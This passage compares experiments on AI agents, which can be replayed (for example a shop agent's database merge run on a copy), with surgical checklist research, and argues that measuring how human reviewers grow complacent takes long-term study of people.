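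The main advantage of studying agents is that an experimenter can run the same task again without the step. The shop agent, for example, can repeat its merge on a copy of the database as often as the experimenter likes. In surgery, nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient in the same condition. Haynes and colleagues decided against randomly assigning the checklist to individual operating rooms because staff would have carried its practices from one room to another. The Norwegian specialties could start using the checklist but not go back, since a team cannot forget a checklist it has learned.

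That advantage covers only the agent. If the owner reads "pass" every morning and gradually stops looking at the customer records, the review has made the shop less safe, and replaying the agent's runs will not show this. Measuring the effect requires studying people over weeks or months, which raises the same problems of habit, observation and missing control groups that complicate research on hospital checklists.
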